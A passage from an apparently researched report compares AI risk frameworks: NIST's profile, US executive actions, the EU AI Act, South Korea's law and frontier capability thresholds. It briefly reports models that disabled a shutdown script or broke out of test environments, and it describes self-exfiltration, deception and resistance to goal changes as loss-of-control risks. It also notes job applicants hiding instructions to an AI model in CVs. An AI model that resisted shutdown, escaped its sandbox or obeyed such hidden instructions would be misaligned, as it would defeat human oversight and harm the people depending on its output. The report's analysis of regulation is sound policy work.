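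The profile tags 31 actions with CBRN and 14 with obscene content, and all of them are also tagged with other risks. Sharing is harmless when the action is specific. For example, one action under Govern is to plan tests, before developing highly capable models, of whether a model could misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities, which names both risks. Sharing is less helpful when the action is broad. MS-2.3-004, which is to use a purpose-built testing environment such as NIST's Dioptra, has seven tags, more than any other action, but includes no guidance on what to test for any of them.

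### Tags that do not fit

In the April draft, NIST planned to put the profile on a website where organisations could look up actions by keyword or by risk. Several relevant actions lack the right tag, so a search by risk would miss them.

| Action | Tags in the profile | Tag a reader would expect |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.10-001: attack the system to see whether it reveals personal data, among other things | Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity; Intellectual Property | Data Privacy |
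| MP-2.3-003: check the facts in generated output | Information Integrity | Confabulation |
| MG-3.2-005: filter out harmful, false or illegal content | Information Integrity; Harmful Bias; Dangerous Content; Obscene Content | CBRN |
| GV-6.2-005: have procedures for redundant data, including model weights | Harmful Bias | Information Security |

The first row is the most surprising, because the action belongs to the subcategory on privacy risk. A privacy officer who looks up Data Privacy will find 29 actions, but not this one. Similarly, a hospital worried about invented details in patient summaries would find an action on checking sources and citations under Confabulation, but would have to look under Information Integrity for fact-checking.

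The missing CBRN tag matters more because output filters are an obvious safeguard against requests for weapons instructions. Another action, verifying that a system properly handles queries about creating weapons, does have the tag. A developer looking up actions under CBRN will therefore find this check but not the filters.

These errors look like individual oversights that a revision could easily correct, since NIST could choose any tag. The mismatches in China's table come from its design, because TC260 matched technical measures only within a heading, which excluded good matches under other headings.

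Even when an action is tagged correctly, users must still decide much of how to carry it out. Under MP-4.1-009, tagged only Data Privacy, organisations use "approaches to detect the presence of PII or sensitive data" in output, where PII means personally identifiable information, such as an email address. NIST does not set a test or a pass mark.

Whether a model appears to leak personal data can depend on the choice of test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, matches such leakage to NIST's Data Privacy category and uses published benchmark results to grade an early version of GPT-4 on it. The benchmark places an email address in the text that the model receives and measures how often the model reveals it. The model never revealed the address when the text contained no examples of such a disclosure, but it did so in 51%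 of trials after one example and in 84% after three. A company that ran only the first test could report that it had looked for leaks and found none. Eticas gave the model its worst grade, based on the most serious result.

### CBRN and environmental impacts: action or measurement

The 31 CBRN actions are spread over all four functions: 13 under govern, 4 under map, 9 under measure and 5 under manage. On a generous reading, six of them would change the model, its data, or the conditions under which people can use it:

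- Review training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate.
- Set policies for collecting and keeping data that take the disclosure of CBRN information into account.
- Set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release.
- Prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable.
- Retrain or retire pre-trained models that perform outside set limits.
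- Publish acceptable use policies that cover illegal uses.

Most of the other 25 involve testing, monitoring, planning or consulting people. For example, organisations should bring in national security professionals, evaluate whether users can get around safety measures, and protect whistleblowers. Such steps can reduce risk indirectly, because a bad test result may stop a release. But each organisation sets its own release thresholds, so two developers could get the same result from the same model and make opposite decisions, both in line with the profile.

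NIST tags training-data removal with CBRN risk, a link missing from the table in edition 1.0 of China's framework. But NIST's wording is weaker. It calls for "reasonable measures" and removal "where appropriate", while TC260 told developers to keep such data out.

All four environmental actions fall under the measure function. The first is to identify the groups or ecosystems that a system might affect, by talking to the communities concerned. The second is to document expected environmental impacts when making design decisions. The third is to measure or estimate a model's energy and water consumption, and to compare the resources needed for training with those needed for use. The fourth is to verify that carbon capture or offset programmes work, and to address misleading green claims. None of the four requires an organisation to limit its consumption.

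NIST's Generative AI Profile mentions distillation and compression in its description of environmental risk. These techniques make smaller versions of a trained model that need less energy to run. None of the profile's actions recommends either technique for reducing environmental impact. Both appear in the tables, but as ways of explaining how a model works, tagged for harmful bias.

There is a case for starting with measurement, because NIST notes that there is no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI, and a company can't set a sensible target for something it can't measure. But NIST also calls the science of measuring AI risks in general immature, and it still suggests a plan to halt dangerous systems.

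### Loss of control and other missing risks

The twelve risks do not include loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks with empirical evidence at the time of writing, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Human-AI Configuration concerns people's attitudes, such as relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it, rather than loss of control over the system. Autonomous agents appear once in the action tables, in a list of security threats that also includes backdoors and model theft.

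Job losses also have no category or tag. NIST mentions labour markets as an example of effects that go beyond a single system, and adds in a footnote that few studies had examined generative AI's impact on them.

The profile does not list loss of control as a risk, but it contains five actions that would help against it. Under GV-1.7-001, organisations have protocols to ensure that they can deactivate a system when necessary. The other four, under Manage 2.4, cover criteria for deactivation, escalation of incidents, remediation, and communication with the people affected. Four of the five actions have the Information Security tag, and one of these also has the value chain tag. The fifth has the Human-AI Configuration tag.

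The missing category affects how an engineer would build a shutdown mechanism. A switch that cuts off access may be enough to handle a hacker or a faulty component, but if the system itself might interfere, someone has to test whether it can reach the switch. TC260 describes models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script, but NIST's actions give readers no particular reason to test for this kind of failure.

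Loss of control may now belong on the list by NIST's own standard. In 2024 the agency included CBRN even though it reported that, in recent research, language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. Its description of the risk begins "In the future". The evidence for loss of control in 2026, which includes industry reports of models that broke out of test environments, is at least as concrete. Escaping a test environment is a long way from people losing the ability to stop a system, but NIST included CBRN despite a similar gap between an answer about a pathogen and a working weapon.

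NIST's 2026 draft on attacks against AI agents comes closest to filling the gap. It should help when an outsider hijacks an agent, but it is less clearly relevant when an agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who give agents their own category, observe that the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. NIST announced in 2024 that future updates might add risks, and the revision now under way would be the obvious place to do so.

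### The instruction to revise

In the AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove the subjects of misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework. More than a year later, NIST has not published a revision of the framework or the profile.

If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, the change would affect three of the twelve risks: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. Together they account for 134 of the 430 tags, or 31%. Forty-five actions, more than a fifth of the profile's total, have no other tags, so deleting the three categories would leave those actions with no stated risk.

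NIST could also keep most of the actions and change the wording. Many of the Information Integrity actions concern the origin of content, which matters as much for detecting a forged invoice as for detecting political misinformation. Uneven performance between languages is a quality problem that companies would want to fix under any administration. The environmental category would be harder to keep by rewording, though the cost of electricity is also a reason to measure consumption.

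### Federal policy in 2026

The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, is a different kind of framework, a set of laws that the administration wants Congress to pass. It followed a December 2025 executive order. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the framework aims to encourage innovation, promote American dominance in AI and override certain state laws. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who called the framework a response to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes".

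Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists the framework's seven pillars as child protection, infrastructure and small business, intellectual property, censorship and free speech, innovation, workforce preparation, and the override of state laws. Only some of these are risks. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists AI-enabled scams, higher energy bills from data centres, and national security among the framework's topics. The framework and NIST's list of twelve risks share some subjects, such as intellectual property, but each includes subjects the other lacks. Workforce preparation, for example, is not on NIST's list.

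The recommendation for frontier models is that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do, and make plans with developers to "mitigate potential concerns". It does not name the concerns, so Congress could satisfy it with a law on cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, and the agencies would then have to decide which measures to take.

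The executive order of 2 June 2026 is much more specific. It mainly addresses one risk, cyberattacks, and pairs it with several measures. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, wider access to AI-enabled defensive tools for state and local authorities, and a higher priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Federal agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for how developers of frontier models deal with the government before release.

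That voluntary framework applies to "covered frontier models". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), these are systems with particularly advanced cybersecurity capabilities, which the government will identify with a classified benchmark. The public therefore cannot check where the threshold is. The framework would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, or an agent that resisted shutdown but was not a capable hacker.

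President Trump's AI executive order gives the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the original draft set 90 days. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Developers can therefore decline to take part. States such as New York and California have set binding rules on frontier models, but a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

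President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the most recent federal text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

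As reported, all three commitments are general measures about who checks a company's work, and none is tied to a named risk. An auditor needs a list of risks to tell that a control is missing, and under these terms the list could come from NIST, the auditor or the company itself. A company with thorough controls against model theft and none against weapons misuse could meet all three commitments.

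## European Union and South Korea: duties attached to levels of risk

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are binding, unlike TC260's framework and NIST's profile. Both acts set a company's duties by the risk tier of its system, regardless of the particular harm. Under the AI Act, for example, software that marks exams and software that prices health insurance are both high-risk, so their makers have the same duties even though the two systems fail in different ways and hurt different people. This is group pairing on a large scale, although one of the duties is to identify the specific risks a system poses and choose measures against them.

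### The four tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviews the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses, calls the limited-risk tier "transparency risk".

| Tier | What puts a system in it | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A practice on the list in Article 5 | Ban | 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
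| High risk | Article 6, with Annex I (regulated products) or Annex III (listed uses) | Duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Transparency risk | Contact with people, or generated content (Article 50) | Disclosure, marking and labelling | 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for marking |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | No duties specific to the tier | |

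The tiers can overlap. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Everywhere else it is high-risk, and organisations that use it must also tell people that it is running. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have duties outside the four tiers.

Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them, must support AI literacy among their staff, even when their systems are in the lowest risk tier. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

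### Bans and disclosure

Article 5 originally banned eight practices. Two of them are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The compliance company Modulos lists the others:

- social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment
- predicting crime purely from a person's profile
- indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
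- emotion recognition at work and in education
- biometric sorting of people by traits such as race or religion
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

Fines for these banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent information site about the Act, no assessment, documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful.

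The two newest bans depend partly on a system's safeguards. They cover systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to market a system built for either purpose. It also forbids them to market a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

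These two bans are therefore the closest the Act comes to pairing a specific harm with specific technical measures. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, lists safeguards from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. These safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and reviewing content before the user receives it. Recitals are not binding by themselves, so a provider can use other safeguards that work reliably.

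There is little evidence that the older bans have changed anything. About a year after they began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission said that the enforcement rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities.

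Article 50 of the EU AI Act addresses the risk of deception by requiring disclosure. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content so that software can detect it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), open-source systems are not exempt, and generative systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

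### How a system becomes high-risk

AI can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, through Annex I, covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A medical device that analyses scans is a typical case. The Omnibus narrowed this route by stating that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

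The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if it matches one of the uses listed under an area, and some of those uses are narrow. Under essential services, the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. It also lists credit scoring, with an exception for detecting fraud.

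According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system that matches a listed use is exempt from the tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or performance at work. A provider who relies on the exemption must document the reasoning and register the system.

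Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk tier depends on the purpose its provider intends and is set before anyone uses the system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that having a human make the final decision does not lower the tier, since high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing these guidelines, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page shows a consultation on the draft that ran until 23 July.

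### What the high-risk duties address

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) sets out the requirements for high-risk systems. The last column below matches each requirement to the failure it fits best.

| Article | Duty | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management system | Whatever risks to health, safety or fundamental rights the provider identifies |
| 10 | Data governance | Errors and discrimination learned from poor data |
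| 11 | Technical documentation | Claims of compliance that outsiders cannot check |
| 12 | Record-keeping and logs | Failures that nobody can trace afterwards |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Misuse by people who do not know the system's limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | Wrong outputs that take effect because nobody steps in |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Wrong results, breakdowns in unusual conditions, attacks |

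Articles 11 and 12 do little to prevent harm directly, but they help others find it and establish what went wrong. Article 10 has the clearest link to a single risk, because it requires providers to look for bias in their data and correct it. A company can hardly measure whether its software disadvantages disabled people without knowing who is disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

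None of the seven articles lists specific harms and their remedies. Article 9 makes the provider do this, in a process that continues for as long as the system is in use. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse;
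3. evaluate further risks that come to light in monitoring after release;
4. adopt "appropriate and targeted risk management measures".

A provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for any risk that remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk left after these measures must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

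The AI Act thus requires providers to pair risks directly with countermeasures but does not specify the pairings itself. Each provider records them in its own documentation, which authorities and assessment bodies use to check compliance.

Article 9 covers only those risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a hiring tool may put recruiters out of work, but no design change would prevent that while leaving the tool useful. Its provider therefore has no duty under Article 9 to find a countermeasure.

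### Example: a hiring tool

The European Commission's draft examples include a tool that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data. Recruiters see a score, a label such as "high fit", or a list of the top five. The tool is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but it is a primary input to their decision. Because the tool evaluates personal traits, it probably also counts as profiling, which would rule out an exemption.

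Small differences in function can change whether recruitment software is classed as high-risk. Software that files CVs in a searchable database, or that only schedules interviews, is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs falls outside the listed use because the employer does not control it. Targeted advertisements for vacancies are high-risk, while general advertising for the company as a workplace is not.

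The provider of the ranking tool must now carry out the steps in Article 9. The Commission identifies one risk in this short list, which is that the tool could rank women or disabled people too low or exclude them. The other items are invented for illustration.

| Risk | Possible measure | Related duty |
|---|---|---|
| The tool copies past discrimination | Compare results between groups before release; correct the data or the model | Article 10 |
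| The tool misreads unusual CVs or career breaks | Test with varied CVs; send doubtful cases to a recruiter | Article 15 |
| Applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs | Remove invisible text; test with manipulated files | Article 15 |
| Recruiters read only the top five | Show a sample of lower-ranked CVs; require a reason for each rejection | Article 14 |
| An employer uses the scores to decide on promotions | State the permitted use; restrict access to old scores | Article 13 |

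Each row is a direct pairing that an engineer could act on. The difficulty is deciding when a measure has done enough. Suppose that, in a test with equally qualified applicants, the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women, so the women's rate is 80% of the men's. A provider that set its minimum at 80% could release the tool, while one that chose 90% would have to keep working on it. Article 9 requires thresholds to suit the system's purpose but gives no figure. An authority could reject the first provider's threshold as unsuitable, but it would have to make that argument case by case.

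### Harmonised standards and the new dates

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could supply such figures, or at least an agreed method of measurement. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, a system that follows these standards has a presumption of conformity. The provider then does not have to persuade the authorities from scratch that its own method meets the law. For the hiring tool, a standard might specify which groups to compare and how many test applications a provider needs.

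The standards were not ready in time for the duties that depend on them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only after it confirmed that enough standards and other support tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but might have to meet them without finished standards. At least some of the work on standards was still at an early stage in July 2026, since the Omnibus instructs the Commission to request standards for complying with the AI Act and older product laws together.

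Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, they can do this only if they also apply standards or equivalent common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If these don't exist, the manufacturer needs a third-party assessment, which can be expensive.

The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

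Until then, the Act's main countermeasure for the risks in its high-risk tier is not in force. Those risks include biased hiring and credit scoring, wrong accusations of cheating in exams, and errors in asylum decisions. Other laws still apply. A rejected job applicant can rely on discrimination law, data protection law covers personal information, and medical devices have their own safety rules. But the AI Act does not yet require the hiring tool's provider to test for discrimination or keep the logs that might help the applicant prove it.

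If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The hiring tool could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and remain in use for years without having to meet Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Articles 9 to 15, does not apply directly. A factory robot's safety software may still be classified as high-risk, but its countermeasures have to come from the machinery rules.

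### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists high-impact AI, high-performance AI and generative AI as the three regulated areas. Providers of generative AI have transparency duties similar to those in the EU. The list has no counterpart to the EU's bans.

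South Korea's "high-impact AI" category corresponds to the EU's high-risk tier. The law firm Shin & Kim describes it as AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. Use in one of the ten high-impact areas is not enough for AI to qualify, because the decree's criteria also include how severe and frequent the risks are and how they affect fundamental rights.

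South Korea requires operators of high-impact AI to create and carry out a plan to protect users, arrange for people to supervise the system and intervene, and document their trust and safety measures. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators must "make efforts" to assess the AI's impact on fundamental rights before building it into a product or service.

High-performance AI is the only category that does not depend on how a system is used. It covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers) in total. Their operators may have to maintain a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout the system's life. A system can also be high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Officials called the legal safety duties for high-performance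 models a world first. That could be true only among individual countries, because EU duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the science ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary pause on fines. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, become possible on 22 January 2027. The ministry can already inspect companies and order corrections. Apart from the ten or so requests to confirm high-impact status, there is little public evidence of how the law works in practice.

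### How the two laws compare

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Ten, including two from December 2026 | None among the three regulated areas |
| Listed uses | Eight areas in Annex III, plus regulated products | Ten high-impact areas |
| Main duties for these uses | Articles 9 to 15 | User protection plan, human oversight and documentation, among others |
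| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Mandatory for some deployers | Operators must make efforts to carry one out |
| Very large models | Separate duties for models with systemic risk | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties for listed uses in October 2026 | Not yet applicable | In force, with fines suspended |

Both laws attach a group of measures to a risk tier and let companies choose the specific countermeasures. The EU law gives more instructions on how to choose. Article 9 sets out what a provider must look for, which kinds of measure to prefer and when to test, and later articles add separate duties on data and cybersecurity. The name of Korea's "user protection plan" identifies whom an operator must protect, but not the harms to protect them from.

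Both the EU and South Korea regulate the hiring tool, with some differences in who has to act. In the EU, an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. In Shin & Kim's English summary of the Korean law, a deployer is a company that offers products or services built on someone else's AI, which would not obviously include an employer that only uses the tool to hire its own staff. The EU requires deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights only in certain cases, such as use by public authorities or for credit scoring, so a private employer would usually not have to do so for hiring. South Korea expects an effort to assess the impact of high-impact AI in general, but does not strictly require an assessment.

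### Risks outside the lists

Dhiman reports that scholars describe the EU's risk tiers as largely top-down and static. A system's tier depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list, rather than on how likely or severe the harm is in practice, and critics object that such a list is a poor guide to danger. OhmyNews reports that South Korea has no national system for AI agents' identities, permissions and retirement, although its AI safety institute has been preparing risk management principles for agents with Singapore.

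The European Commission found that most chatbots for emotional support match no use in Annex III unless they are medical devices or recognise emotions. Two such chatbots could give the same harmful advice to a user in crisis, and only the one that recognises emotions from the user's voice would be high-risk under Annex III, even though that feature has little to do with the advice. Both chatbots would have to disclose under Article 50 that they are machines, but their users probably know this already.

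The Commission also compared the Act with 3,791 incidents that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law. That figure does not show how many had no legal remedy at all, because it combines the two groups. About 30% needed closer study, and among these the Commission found several gaps or doubtful cases:

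- No ban covered sexual deepfakes. The Omnibus has since added one.
- Political disinformation falls within the area of democratic processes, but not clearly within any of its listed uses.
- The ban on manipulation may cover scams, but only if they cause significant financial harm.

The incident data come mostly from media reports around the world, which often give too little detail to classify a case. The data are good enough to show that gaps exist but can't be used to measure them.

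The EU AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses can be changed. The Commission can add a use to Annex III, the high-risk list, on its own if the use belongs to one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Banning another use requires new legislation, and the first review of the eight areas is not due until August 2028. In a consultation with 547 responses, around 20% of respondents suggested additions or changes to Annex III. The Commission reported that many respondents considered the list adequate, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied.

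The stronger defence of fixed duties is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a hiring tool keeps logs, comes with instructions and lets a recruiter overrule it, without first proving how likely it is to discriminate. Companies can also plan for the duties before they have any data on failures. This argument works well for Articles 11 to 13 but is weaker for Article 9, where the inspector has to judge whether the provider found the right risks and reduced them far enough. It also assumes that a system's risk tier is clear, but researchers could not classify 40% of the systems they examined.

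Neither law yet has the enforcement record needed to settle the question. Evidence will probably come first from South Korea, because it can start imposing fines more than ten months before the EU's duties for hiring tools begin.

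## Frontier models: thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold ties safeguards to what a model can do, regardless of how its buyers use it. A developer names a severe risk, defines the level of capability at which it becomes serious, tests its models for that level, and applies stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The EU's high-risk tier depends instead on a system's intended use. South Korea's threshold is based on the computing power used in training, set at 10²⁶ operations, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

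Companies used this method before any legislature adopted it, and they still decide most of the details. The EU's code of practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all call for capability thresholds, but none of them sets one.

### From a risk to a safeguard

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to follow the EU code and California's law. Its entry on cyberattacks runs as follows:

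1. The risk is a model that carries out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for no more than human experts would cost.
2. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.
3. The developer tests the model with methods that bring out its full ability, so that a poor prompt does not hide what it can do.
4. Before developing such a model, the developer must be able to protect the weights from most attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of users who want the advanced hacking capabilities.

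Protection against theft has to come first because anyone who steals the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore need to predict when their models will reach a threshold, and the EU code requires them to publish or file these estimates as part of their frameworks.

An earlier METR draft has comparable entries for other risks:

| Risk | Threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
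| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert-level guidance that makes non-experts much more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill over 100 people | Filter hazardous data from training; protect the weights; check users' identity; monitor use; train the model to refuse, even under attack |
| Automated AI research | Roughly doubles the pace of progress, or replaces entry-level researchers at a fraction of the cost | Protect the weights more strongly; before internal use, obtain approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model will not sabotage the company |

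Of the three entries, only the weapons entry includes filtering of training data, and only the AI research entry includes a safety case. METR offers these direct pairings of risks and safeguards as illustrations. It warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient and that scores on public benchmarks do not clearly translate into real-world harm. The AI research entry calls for a level of security that, according to the draft, nobody had yet developed.

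### The EU's code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

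The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

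- **CBRN:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

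Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include major accidents, privacy, non-human welfare, and concentration of power. They then consider where each risk might come from, using a list of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 other factors, such as access to tools or the number of users. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

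These conditions can exclude many risks. Public mental health is among the examples, so a signatory has to consider whether users might become emotionally dependent on its model. But people can also become attached to older and weaker models, so the signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and drop it. It would have to explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the AI Office could disagree.

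For each risk that remains, the signatory defines risk tiers, which are levels of model capability and are separate from the Act's four tiers for AI systems. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. The signatory may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless that risk is one of the four named risks.

The signatory must also describe the safety and security measures it would need at each tier. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, add measures, and reassess the risks.

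### One list of safety measures for all four risks

The chapter gives eight examples of safety measures in a single list:

- filtering training data
- monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- releasing the model in stages, for instance to vetted users first
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risks
- techniques that offer strong quantitative guarantees about behaviour
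- identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents
- emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning transparent or stopping it from subverting its other safeguards

No item mentions CBRN, cyber offence or manipulation. The last item fits loss of control best, as does the data-filtering example of removing data that might lead a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, but neither names that risk. The list also omits the removal of data on weapons, a measure that NIST tags with CBRN. The list therefore pairs its measures with systemic risks as a group, and signatories may choose other measures if these are appropriate and withstand attempts to get around them.

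The security measures are more specific. An appendix lists 25 of them, each with its own objective. For example, email filters reduce the risk of phishing, and background checks reduce the risk of hiring a spy. A signatory can replace any measure with another that meets the same objective. At a minimum, it has to plan for threats from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks.

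Most of these direct pairings match countermeasures to ways of stealing or sabotaging a model rather than to the four systemic risks. The closest match to a systemic risk is the use of sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Self-exfiltration would be one way for people to lose control of a model.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents also vary with the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reporting is still a general measure, because every kind of incident leads to the same sort of report.

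### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

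- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
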